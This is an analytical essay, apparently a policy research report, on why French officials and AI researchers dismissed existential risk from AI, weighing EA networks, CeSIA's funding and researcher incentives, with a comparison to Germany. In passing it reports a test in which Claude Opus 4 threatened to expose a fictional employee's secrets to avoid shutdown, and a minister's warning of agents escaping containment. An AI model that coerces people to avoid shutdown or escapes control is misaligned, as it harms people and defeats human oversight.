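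Conference attendance offers a partial check. *Number of EAs per capita by country* (OscarD, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, charted a later survey, and a reader replied with attendance figures for the movement's London conference that year. Britain sent 675 people, the United States 214, Germany 95 and the Netherlands 61. France was not among the top four, so it sent at most 61, or 0.9 per million people, compared with 3.4 per million for the Netherlands. Paris is a short train ride from London, so distance does not explain the low French attendance. Another reader found that national income per head accounted for most of the variation between countries in the density of effective altruists, but France is nearly as rich as Britain.

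The French numbers grew, or were never at the very bottom of the range. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* counts France among the countries with at least 30 respondents, or at least 0.4 per million inhabitants.

Density is only a rough guide to influence, since Norway's few dozen respondents could all be students. The network explanation depends on how many people are paid to work on AI risk and can get a meeting with an official. In 2019, 24% of British respondents had worked at an effective-altruist organisation at some point, compared with 15% of all respondents. The policy worker put France's whole AI safety community at about 20 people in mid-2024.

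### EffiSciences, CeSIA and Pause IA

Those 20 or so people owed a lot to EffiSciences, a non-profit founded in January 2022 to steer French scientific research towards the century's most serious problems. It worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, who helped to run it, reported in mid-2023 that it had four employees and about 20 volunteers. It had reached 700 students, of whom 30 were turning towards careers in AI safety.

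Its most successful programme was ML4Good, a ten-day course usually held in a rented lodge in the countryside. Participants programmed for up to seven hours a day, until they could build a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) from scratch, and spent their evenings on the arguments about AI risk. Of the 36 people who attended the first two French courses, 16 became "highly involved" in the field. The courses cost about €900 a place, or €32,400 in total, which is about €2,000 for each of those 16.

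The organisers were judging their own work, and "highly involved" could mean anything from having a policy job to writing blog posts. But even if the real cost was five times higher, it was tiny by the standards of French AI policy, so the expense of producing advocates does not explain any shortage of them in France in 2023.

EffiSciences also taught a course for credit at the École normale supérieure in Paris, at its sister school in Paris-Saclay and in the country's most prestigious AI master's programme. The course worked less well as recruitment. Five of the forty students who attended wanted further training. Many of the best students were looking for internships in France and could not find any in AI safety, so donors had helped to create interest but not the jobs that would keep interested people in the country.

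EffiSciences was also not yet trying to influence the government. Dana and colleagues wrote that they intended to leave promoting concrete policies to other organisations for the time being, although they planned to do more on AI governance over the following year. That summer, LeCun was calling existential risk ridiculous and Mensch was asking Macron about European champions. The AI Commission held its hearings from that September to February 2024.

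The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) grew out of EffiSciences just afterwards. CeSIA dates its creation to March 2024, the month the Commission reported, but its fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, gives May. Its budget for the first 12 months was $338,000: $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for research grants, internships and events, and $52,000 for offices and other expenses. It had already raised $150,000 of this. Mistral's first funding round, a year earlier, was more than 300 times as large as CeSIA's budget.

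Florent Berthet, CeSIA's head of operations, told potential donors on the same page that the centre had begun talking to public institutions about technical work but had not yet started policy advocacy. So the policy worker was right about the absence, at least for the AI Commission's report. One would-be donor thought French efforts were severely underfunded for a country about to host a summit, but said the page's high minimum, short deadline and low visibility had prevented him from giving through it.

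More money did arrive, though none of the funders identified here was French. By the end of 2024 CeSIA had received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden and a new Swedish foundation. CeSIA did not publish the amounts. Open Philanthropy is not on CeSIA's list of main funders, but the list leaves out smaller grants. The European Union's Erasmus+ programme paid for some ML4Good courses, and Ryan Kidd, an AI safety researcher in California, provided most of the money for a textbook.

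By then CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers. It advised nine French YouTubers, and one of their videos reached three million views. It also published an opinion piece, supported by Bengio, that called for red lines that no AI developer may cross. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, CeSIA and two other organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Siméon Campos, another founder of EffiSciences, went on to run SaferAI, a non-profit that works on how companies should manage AI risks.

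Pause IA, the French branch of the PauseAI movement, openly campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, the policy that a government with a national champion would like least. CeSIA, by contrast, mostly sought the trust of institutions. In July 2024, when Pause IA was writing its reply to the AI Commission, it had not yet registered as an association, and one of the people working there had just voted for the first time.

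### Whether the absence is itself cultural

A defender of the cultural explanation can accept everything so far and ask why France had so few effective altruists. Most of the movement's writing is in English. The movement relies on private donors, while people in France tend to expect the state to pay for research. It also owes a great deal to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone, which French moral philosophers have mostly regarded as an odd English doctrine. If these are the reasons, culture still explains why French elites dismissed the risk, but indirectly, by keeping the movement small in France.

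Language probably mattered, but it can't account for most of the gap. A reader of OscarD calculated that, among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, English-speaking members had 4.03 respondents per million people in the 2022 survey and the other members had 2.96. Dutch and Scandinavian readers have unusually good English, so the Czech Republic is a better comparison, and it was also ahead of France in 2018.

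Attitudes to philanthropy matter less than they seem to, because CeSIA got its money from abroad. French donors didn't need to change their minds.

The French groups got around the objection about ethics by making a case for AI safety that doesn't require anyone to become a utilitarian. EffiSciences presented itself as a project for scientists and put climate change alongside AI. CeSIA prefers to show officials failures that AI systems have already produced, and it avoids theoretical ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Leading French universities agreed to accredited courses on AI safety within about a year and a half of EffiSciences' founding, and its organisers advised others that a couple of emails might be enough to get started. This is hard to reconcile with deep cultural resistance, at least among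 scientists.

French people who did join the effective-altruist movement were not put off by AI either. In 2018, more of them chose AI than global poverty as the top priority, whereas only 14% of effective altruists in Britain put AI first. But these French members had chosen to join, so their views are weak evidence of what French people in general think.

Chance may explain more than any of this. Estonia had by far the highest density in the 2022 survey, but when people asked its organisers how they had done it, one said they did not know and another credited luck, since the small country had found a few active organisers early on. Local money apparently wasn't the reason. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, is one of the largest donors to work on AI risk, but an organiser said that as far as he knew Tallinn had not given significant sums directly to building the Estonian community.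 If a few energetic people can make that much difference, France may have found its own a few years late. Estonia also weakens the first step of the network explanation, because it suggests that people can build a community before large grants arrive.

Culture could still have delayed the French groups. But they grew quickly once somebody tried to start them, so the delay looks more like chance than firm opposition in France.

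There is also little evidence of the reverse effect, in which official ridicule scares funders away. The approaching summit made France more attractive to people who cared about AI risk, and CeSIA's list of funders grew while the French government was moving safety down the agenda.

### Silence and hostility

A lack of advocates explains ignorance of existential risk better than it explains contempt for it. Governments mostly ignore risks that nobody presses them about, rather than publicly dismissing them. The organisers of the Paris summit had heard of existential risk, at least through Bletchley and the open letters, and chose to mock it. They must have had some intellectual, commercial or diplomatic reason to do so, which the lack of advocates doesn't explain.

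The absence could, however, have made the danger easier to mock. An official who calls a danger science fiction in front of a respected colleague who believes in it risks an argument and perhaps some embarrassment. In Paris in 2023, there was usually no such colleague in the room. On this reading, the network explanation accounts for why the dismissal met so little resistance at home, which is a narrower question than the policy worker hoped to answer.

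More advocates might even have increased the hostility. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded people who worried about existential risk as very fringe. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. So in North America, where effective-altruist money was most plentiful, ordinary computer scientists remained unconvinced for years. The money funded a separate network of non-profits, training programmes and online forums, which gained influence by other routes.

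Such a route would be harder in Paris, where the state takes much of its technical advice from senior academics and graduates of the grandes écoles. A young non-profit with foreign donors has little standing with them, and its critics can easily describe it as an American import. CeSIA seems to have understood this and cultivated ties with universities. On its Manifund page, it listed a more polarised debate as one way the project could fail, and mentioned signs of a split in France between people who study AI's present harms and people who worry about its future dangers.

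It is also unclear whether advocates were absent, as the policy worker thought, or whether the AI Commission ignored them, as Pause IA complained. Both can be true if there were only about 20 specialists, but if the Commission knew of them and chose not to hear them, it would have ignored a larger network too.

### What happened when advocates arrived

France had some advocates by February 2025, so the summit was a real test of this explanation. CeSIA had held round tables with Mistral, the OECD, the data-protection regulator CNIL, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the national testing laboratory LNE, and had presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of the organisations involved. The final report of the summit's expert consultation cited CeSIA's contribution 11 times. CeSIA's series of debates was an official side event, and it had brought Bengio and Stuart Russell, a leading British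 AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, to a symposium in Paris.

The summit agenda still left out loss of control, and Bouverot still said there was no evidence of it. These advocates had reached the organisers, at least in writing, but failed to change the programme. Mistral's staff had attended the same discussions, yet in 2026 Mensch dismissed the risk more bluntly than ever, though nobody has reported whether he attended himself. The list of contacts also comes from CeSIA, which had a reason to impress its funders. The 11 citations in a consultation report show that somebody read CeSIA's submission, but they don't show that anyone agreed with it.

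A defender of the explanation could reasonably argue that eight employees had less than a year to change the minds of a president's envoy and a company worth billions, while British advocates had been at work for far longer before the Bletchley summit. That argument can't hold indefinitely, though, because if defenders can always say that advocates need a few more years, no result could count against the explanation.

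CeSIA advised on setting up the French government's planned national centre for evaluating AI models, which was to have LNE as one of its two parent bodies. CeSIA may have improved the centre, but it wasn't the reason for it. The government announced the centre in May 2024, when CeSIA was at most two months old and had not started policy advocacy, and the AI Commission had already recommended that France acquire this capacity.

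So advocates' effect by early 2025 was weak or slow. The French government changed its tone in 2026, but only after a summer of serious incidents, which makes it hard to say how much the advocates contributed. They may have helped by having proposals ready when officials wanted them.

### What to expect in other countries

If networks determine how governments respond, British officials should have been the most receptive in Europe. The Dutch, Swedes, Norwegians and Swiss should have been more receptive than the French, with the Germans somewhere in between. The explanation also requires that advocates reached officials before the officials started to worry, because a government that is already worried will attract and fund its own advocates.

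Government attention to AI risk might depend on how many effective altruists a country has, or on whether paid specialists work close to the government. Norway and Estonia can help test this, because both have many effective altruists for their size but no large organisation devoted to AI risk. If their governments take the risk unusually seriously, the number of effective altruists matters most. If they give it no more attention than their neighbours do, the presence of paid specialists matters most and the densities in the table are irrelevant.

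Italy and Spain are the hardest cases for this explanation. Both had even fewer respondents than France in 2018, as each ranked below Poland, which came just after France. Their officials had no more domestic advocates to contradict them than French officials did, so if a lack of advocates is enough to produce open dismissal, they should have mocked the risk at least as freely. If they mostly said nothing about it, French officials had some further reason to speak.

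## The incentives of French AI researchers as an explanation

French officials heard from few people who worried about AI existential risk, but they had plenty of AI researchers to advise them. According to the incentive explanation, what those researchers said depended on who employed and funded them and whose respect they needed. As with the companies, this explanation doesn't require anyone to be insincere.

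### Who pays for AI research in France

CNRS, the computing institute Inria and the universities hire their permanent researchers mostly as civil servants. Since a 2020 reform, new recruits have started on at least about twice the minimum wage, now some €3,600 a month before deductions. Technology companies can pay several times as much, but civil servants are very hard to fire. A CNRS researcher would keep their post and salary whether they publicly warned that AI might kill everyone or dismissed the idea.

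Grants pay for much of the rest, including many doctoral students, engineers and computers. The 2018 AI plan created four institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice. In 2024 the government chose nine "AI clusters" to share €360 million, and a separate €73 million programme funds work on energy-efficient AI, trustworthy AI and the mathematics behind both. Companies are involved in much of this work. CNRS, Inria and the university PSL founded the Paris institute, PRAIRIE, with partners that included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

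Under a scheme called CIFRE, a company hires a doctoral student for three years, a public laboratory supervises the thesis, and the state pays the company €14,000 a year towards the salary. Across all subjects, about 1,700 doctorates a year begin this way. Guillaume Lample of Mistral wrote his CIFRE thesis at Facebook's Paris laboratory, which opened in 2015. A 2019 law also lets public researchers spend up to half their time in a company. Cordelia Schmid, a leading specialist in computer vision, has divided her time between Inria and Google since 2018. Google opened a Paris centre for about 300 AI researchers and engineers in February 2024, a month before the AI Commission reported.

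### Four mechanisms

Employers' interests are the most obvious way these arrangements could lead researchers to dismiss existential risk. If AI rules would hurt a company, its researchers have a reason to find the case for those rules weak, or at least to keep quiet if they find it strong.

Dependence on grants, by contrast, should produce silence about existential risk more often than ridicule. A laboratory that wants a share of €360 million has to promise trained students, industrial partners and useful systems. Applicants don't have to deny that AI could destroy humanity to win the money, but those who think the whole line of research may be too dangerous are in an awkward position.

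The reputational risk comes from colleagues. If the most admired people in a field call an idea ridiculous, a doctoral student who takes it seriously may look foolish to the people who will decide on their next job.

Selection explains researchers' views by who takes the job, rather than by the job changing anyone's mind. People who already doubted the risk are more willing to build AI, and companies and ministries are more willing to hire or appoint them. Those who worry about the risk go elsewhere, perhaps to a safety team in London.

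| Mechanism | Who should dismiss the risk most | What should change what they say |
|---|---|---|
| Employer interest | Staff of companies that rules would hurt | A new employer with different interests |
| Dependence on grants | Researchers who need money for applied projects | Public money for safety research |
| Reputational cost | Junior researchers, when speaking in public | Respected colleagues voicing concern |
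| Selection | People on record as sceptics before they got the job | Nothing about the job |

Anonymous surveys help to distinguish selection from employer interest and concern for reputation. The last two can both make researchers understate their worries, so researchers should sound more worried when nobody can identify them. If selection is the explanation, anonymity should make no difference. The best evidence would come from following the same people as they change jobs, which nobody seems to have done in France on any significant scale.

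There is some testimony that these mechanisms exist, though it does not come from France. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, most of them from universities and leading AI companies, about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that people in universities avoided it for fear of losing funding. Participants at the companies also described a selection effect in which "deep believers" leave academia to join them. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

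French researchers employed as civil servants are better protected from financial incentives than most academics, because their own salaries do not depend on grants. Some dismissed existential risk anyway. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, then a professor at a public university, attacked the idea of the singularity in 2017. His employer's interests cannot easily explain his position, but concern for his reputation or the arguments themselves might.

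### The members of the AI Commission

The AI Commission had 15 members, including its two chairs. Seven worked for or advised companies: Yann LeCun (Meta), Joëlle Barral (Google), Arthur Mensch and Cédric O (Mistral), Luc Julia (Renault), Bernard Charlès (Dassault Systèmes) and Nozha Boujemaa (IKEA). The others included an economist, a law professor, a trade unionist and two people from Inria. None was known for work on AI safety.

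In its reply to the Commission, Pause IA alleged that LeCun, Mensch, O and Barral had conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is a situation, not an offence, and in that sense the charge is plainly right, because all four had ties to developers of large models and the Commission was advising the government on how to treat such developers. O's position was the most delicate. France's transparency authority reviews the private work of former ministers for three years after they leave office. He had left in May 2022, so he was still under its supervision when the government appointed him in September 2023.

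It is harder to show that the conflicts produced the passage on existential risk. Mensch and O had a commercial interest in light rules through Mistral, and LeCun's employer wanted to keep publishing its models. But Barral worked for Google, whose head of AI research, Demis Hassabis, had signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. If she had simply followed her employer, she would have had no reason to call the danger remote. Google did have an interest in light regulation, but that is a separate conflict.

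In the members' defence, their affiliations were public, and a commission without anyone who had built a large model would have known less about its subject. Four members also could not have dictated the report of a fifteen-member commission. LeCun and Mensch have responded to suspicion mostly by casting it on the companies that warn of disaster. None of this justifies the commission's overall balance, because the government could have kept all four and also appointed someone who disagreed with them.

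The way the Commission's members were selected explains their views better than pressure on them does. Julia had published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist") in 2019. LeCun argued against fear of an AI takeover that same year, and again on the BBC in June 2023. Whoever chose the members could have guessed what both would say. But they may not have been chosen for their views, since a minister who asked only for France's best-known names in AI would have got much the same people.

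Public researchers also had interests at stake. The Commission recommended an "AI exception" for public research, with lighter administration and more attractive careers. A report that warned that AI could cause a catastrophe would have made this harder to ask for, though a sufficiently alarmed government might have paid for safety research instead.

### LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun had been a professor at New York University for ten years when Facebook hired him in December 2013, and he kept the post afterwards. His well-known statements against existential risk all date from after he was hired, so they are not evidence of what he would have said without the company. His departure from Meta in late 2025 is a better test, because if the company's interests had been sustaining his opinion, it should have softened once he left.

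Yann LeCun continued to say the same things about existential risk after he left Meta. He did become franker about the company, and in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times* he criticised its handling of the Llama 4 model and its new AI leadership. This suggests that the job probably had restrained him on some subjects, but his views on existential risk stayed the same without that restraint.

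A defender of the incentive explanation can answer that LeCun only exchanged one interest for another. His new company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), has its headquarters in Paris and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It is building systems with world models, which LeCun says today's AI lacks, so his technical argument is also its pitch to investors. But Meta's main AI products were language models, whereas AMI competes with them and could profit from public fear of them by selling its own systems as the controllable kind. LeCun has not started to warn that language models could wipe people out, which counts a little in favour of his sincerity.

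Geoffrey Hinton had a job similar to Yann LeCun's but came to a different opinion. Google hired him in 2013, and he too kept a university post. Ten years later he concluded that AI might threaten humanity and resigned, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google. His explanation suggests that a company can affect what a scientist says in public without changing what he believes.

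Younger employees of AI companies have reached Hinton's view too. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory paid her. Palisade recruited through its own contacts and over-represented members of safety teams, so the interviews don't show how common such opinions are. The jobs of people on safety teams also depend on someone taking the risk seriously.

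The behaviour of researchers who resign is harder to explain by salary. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of racing towards superintelligence.

Mistral founders Lample and Mensch came from companies with nearly opposite attitudes to AI existential risk, but now talk about it in much the same way. Lample came from Meta. Mensch had spent more than two years at DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011. Their earlier employers seem to have had little influence on their views, although the two have since acquired the same commercial interest.

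LeCun probably matters more as a cause of other people's incentives than as a product of his own. He founded the research group whose Paris laboratory trained many of the city's AI researchers, and he is the only Turing Award winner among France's AI pioneers, at home or abroad, whom the government regularly consults. A student in Paris who contradicted him in 2023 was contradicting the person whose good opinion mattered most. A student in Montreal had the opposite problem, because the most eminent researcher there was Yoshua Bengio. Such incentives could spread LeCun's honest judgment until it looked like a national attitude.

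### What surveys of AI researchers found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them responded, 15% of those with working addresses. The invitation was vague about the subject so that worried people would not be especially likely to reply. On one question, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species.

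The median estimate was 5% among researchers with first degrees from Europe or North America, and 10% among those with first degrees from Asia. It was also 5% in both universities and industry, which is some evidence against the idea that company salaries make researchers dismissive. The matching medians are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because people asked for a small probability tend to write 5% or 10%, so the median can stay at one of those numbers even when opinion shifts.

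A successor survey took place in December 2024 but was published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people replied, about 10% of those invited, and the analysis used 1,580 of the responses. The median on the same question had doubled to 10%, but this exaggerates the change because answers cluster at a few popular numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% to 51% a year earlier, depending on the wording. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, since those companies publish less than they used to. Its answers also predate the incidents of 2026.

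This method has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction, and linked the preoccupation with such scenarios to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy did fund that survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argued that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

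They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers. Only about 3% named existential risk, while another 4% named alignment and control and 11% named malicious use. The two results are compatible, because somebody can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud next year. But each team asked the kind of question that suited its view of the subject and got an answer that suited it too. Neither survey measures how many researchers dismiss the risk rather than rank it below other worries.

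O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4% elsewhere). Researchers may have adopted views that suit their employers, but the results would fit equally well if people who already held these views were more likely to join firms.

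Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with ideas from AI safety such as instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with these ideas.

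Sceptics may dismiss the case for existential risk because they have not read it. But people also avoid reading about dangers they have already decided are silly, and most of the safety researchers surveyed came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which strengthens the link between knowledge and worry in the sample. LeCun has debated Bengio for years, so he almost certainly knows the case. Ignorance is a more likely explanation for the many researchers who never had a professional reason to look into it.

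About 35% of respondents to Field's survey agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which is almost word for word Mensch's claim about unplugging. Academics agreed slightly more than people in industry did, the opposite of what we would expect if employers' interests shaped researchers' views. But the survey had fewer than 20 respondents from industry, so the difference could easily be chance.

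The newest survey is also small. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the commercial publisher Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% thought it not plausible at all.

### The missing French data

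None of these surveys reports a result for France, and readers can infer almost nothing about French views from the European median of 5%. In an invented example, 100 European graduates answer, 12 of them French. Of the other 88, 35 answer below 5%, 20 answer exactly 5% and 33 answer above it. The median is then 5% whether all 12 French respondents answer zero or all 12 answer 50%.

In interviews by Field and colleagues, which are sometimes read as showing that Europeans are sceptical, several participants reported scepticism in Europe, particularly in Germany and Britain, but about an intelligence explosion rather than extinction. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative, and France does not come up. If British researchers are as doubtful as this suggests, it is a little odd that their government organised the Bletchley summit. Researchers' opinions may have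 less influence on governments than the incentive explanation assumes.

The data already collected may include answers from researchers in France. *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* notes that the anonymised responses to the 2023 survey are public, and O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents where they worked. About 1,100 of their respondents lived in the European Union. If a sixth of those were in France, that would be about 180 people, of whom perhaps six named existential risk. Six people are too few to compare France with another country, let alone to divide between Meta, Google and the universities.

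A survey designed to test this explanation could do much better. Meta and Google DeepMind both have laboratories in Paris, staffed partly by graduates of the same schools, and the heads of the two companies' AI research took opposite sides on existential risk in 2023. If DeepMind's Paris staff were clearly more worried than Meta's, then employers, or who joins them, would matter. If the two groups answered alike, something they share as Parisians would be the more likely explanation. Asking half the respondents anonymously and half by name would show how much concern for reputation affects their answers.

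### Predictions for other countries and years

If employers' interests matter most, researchers in Spain and Italy, few of whom work for a company that builds leading models, should be less dismissive of existential risk than those in Paris. Researchers in London should also be more willing to voice concern, because DeepMind is a major employer there and its founders have done so.

If grants shape what researchers say about existential risk, we should see a different pattern. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes earn much of their budget from applied research contracts, so German researchers should be at least as reluctant as the French to discuss the risk, though not especially inclined to mock it. That reluctance should fade in any country where the government starts paying for safety research.

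If concern for reputation explains the dismissal, countries without a sceptical scientist of LeCun's stature should show less open ridicule, even if private opinion is the same, because reputation depends on who is most admired. If selection explains it, what members of government committees said before their appointment should predict what they recommended, regardless of who employed them.

Timing also helps test the incentives explanation. French researchers who dismissed the risk before 2015 cannot have done so to get a job at Facebook's Paris laboratory, which did not yet exist. Civil servants' pay and job security barely changed in the summer of 2026. If public researchers in France became noticeably more worried after that summer's incidents, it was more likely because of the incidents themselves, or because they discovered that colleagues they respected were worried too.

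## Germany, Italy and Spain

In November 2023 the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right German party, opposed classifying all foundation models as high-risk because it thought this would lead to overregulation. In 2025 it asked the German government whether it was considering a moratorium on AI that can modify itself. The AfD may have changed its mind, but a party can also oppose a rule without denying the danger. In 2023 the German, Italian and Spanish governments argued mostly about the AI Act's duties for foundation models. The four explanations are about disbelief in the risk, so a government's vote on those duties is only indirect evidence for or against these explanations.

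### Why Berlin joined the 2023 paper

Aleph Alpha, a start-up founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was Germany's closest equivalent to Mistral. It announced a funding round of about $500 million in early November 2023, days before German, French and Italian officials rejected binding rules for foundation models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called the rejection a "sudden U-turn" under pressure from national AI companies, including Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

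Much larger German interests wanted the same thing. Table.Media reported on 17 November that the main industry federations of Germany and France, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach. Most of BDI's members are manufacturers, which expected to use foundation models rather than build them. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued that a model's size does not measure its risk, and that a developer cannot foresee everything other companies will do with its model. But German data-protection authorities wanted the law to cover these models.

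The German government was divided. The justice and economy ministries formally shared the lead on the AI Act, while the digital ministry negotiated in Brussels. According to a partisan opposition motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament, all three governing parties were at odds over AI, and this had kept the digital minister, Volker Wissing, from influencing the negotiations.

The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of a digital committee meeting on 8 November, shows the disagreement more clearly. The Left party wanted to treat every foundation model as high-risk. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the liberal FDP, Wissing's party, answered that nobody would then develop such models in Europe. Tabea Rößner of the Greens also rejected the Left's plan but supported graduated duties like those her party had proposed in the European Parliament. The Greens also ran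 the economy ministry, yet Funke-Kaiser thanked its representative, Anna Christmann, for a government position that avoided overregulation. The ministry therefore seems to have been closer to the liberals on this question than to some Green members of parliament.

When the committee met six days after the Bletchley summit, the six parties' opening speeches covered facial recognition, disinformation, copyright, energy use and Europe's competitiveness. None mentioned extinction or loss of control. Wissing's objections were also about competition. On 27 December, after negotiators had reached a compromise, he said that the compromise's hurdles for large models disadvantaged new and smaller companies, according to Akin Gump's *Germany, France, and Italy to Agree on Common Position*.

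France may have influenced Germany's position as much as Aleph Alpha did. Euractiv reported that the opposition grew in France and then gained support. On 30 October the French, German and Italian economy ministers had met in Rome to coordinate their AI policies, so Germany had a diplomatic reason to stay close to France. The German transparency register (Lobbyregister) records lobbying by Aleph Alpha, but the relevant entry, *Einführung eines praxistauglichen Durchführungsgesetzes zum AI Act* (2024), concerns how Germany should apply the finished law, so it can't show what influence the company had in 2023.

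The interests of companies that use AI explain Germany's continued opposition to strict AI rules better than the interests of a national champion do. If Berlin's main reason had been to protect Aleph Alpha, the German company with the most to lose from such rules, its opposition should have faded once the company left the frontier. Aleph Alpha had turned to business software and to adapting other companies' models, so in July 2025 it planned to sign the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's code of practice but not the one on systemic risk (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*). Yet earlier that year, the parties forming Germany's next government were discussing how to make the AI Act more "innovation-friendly", with support from several German start-ups, Sifted reported.

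### What German officials said about the danger

The German government came closest to dismissing existential risk in 2023 with the joint paper's claim that AI's risks lie in its applications. But German ministers did not call the danger fiction or accuse those who warned of it of bad faith. In January 2024 the government told parliament that the Bletchley summit was an important milestone and a success, and repeated that regulation should start where risks "concretely arise" (Bundesregierung's *Internationaler Gipfel und Deklaration zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Bletchley Park*).

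The AfD members who had asked about the summit cited a newspaper report that Germany had unsuccessfully demanded mandatory safety tests there. The government did not address this in its answer. If the report was right, Germany asked for mandatory tests at Bletchley and rejected binding duties in Brussels about two weeks later, which would be consistent with a divided government.

By 2025 the German government's attitude looked more like inattention. The AfD asked about an experiment in which the AI model Claude Opus 4 threatened, in 84% of runs, to expose a fictional employee's secrets to avoid being shut down. The government replied that it had no further information on the tests but drew on the International AI Safety Report (Bundesregierung, 2025). It planned no national rules for AI models because EU law already covered them. It had spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in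 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethical AI. It also spent €50 million a year on five university AI centres that do some similar work.

The contrast with France is clearest at the New Delhi summit of February 2026, where Arthur Mensch called extreme risks science fiction. On his way there, Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, was asked whether a super-AI might be dangerous. He said that AI's risks were already visible without one, such as people becoming dependent on AI by handing over most of their usual tasks (MOPO's *„Wenn das jemand baut, sterben alle“*). He changed the subject, and may have been ranking present risks above those of a super-AI, but he did not ridicule the question.

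On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to establish an AI safety and security institute to assess how advanced models affect German cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Bitkom, which had opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, now wanted Germany to copy the British institute as closely as possible. In August, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) still described the German institute's scope as unsettled. When the institute started work at the end of that month, dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* illustrated the "safety" part of its job with a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that overlooks a tumour. Creating the institute shows that Germany took AI's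 dangers seriously, but it does not show that Germany was concerned about extinction.

Wildberger went much further in mid-September, after Dario Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown. The minister warned of AI agents that break out of a protected environment, cooperate and become independent. He said people did not yet have the technical means to control this, and proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also said that AI's risks had gone unheard rather than been underestimated (Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Digitalminister Wildberger fordert Regulierung für KI*). He kept part of the older German view, adding that what matters in the end is what people do with the machines.

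In the same interview, Wildberger complained that Europe controls too little of the AI supply chain and said, "We want AI that is built differently." This counts against the independence version of the industrial explanation, because the German government came to fear both foreign dependence and the technology itself. The timing also counts against the company version. German officials did not mock the risk when Aleph Alpha was competing at the frontier, and their concern rose in 2026, about two years after the company had stopped doing so.

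If the cultural explanation is right, Germany should have been less dismissive than France because of Hans Jonas's precautionary tradition, and it was. But the German government signed the joint paper despite that tradition, and Wildberger's warning followed a summer of incidents that would have alarmed many ministers unfamiliar with Jonas's work.

### AlgorithmWatch and the German experts

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, campaigns for tighter rules and has no AI company to protect. Even so, Loi and colleagues argued in its September 2025 position paper that superintelligence gets too much attention.

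Their first objection is to treating superintelligence as inevitable. Once people assume it's coming, the only political question left is how to align it with human values, and nobody asks which AI systems society wants.

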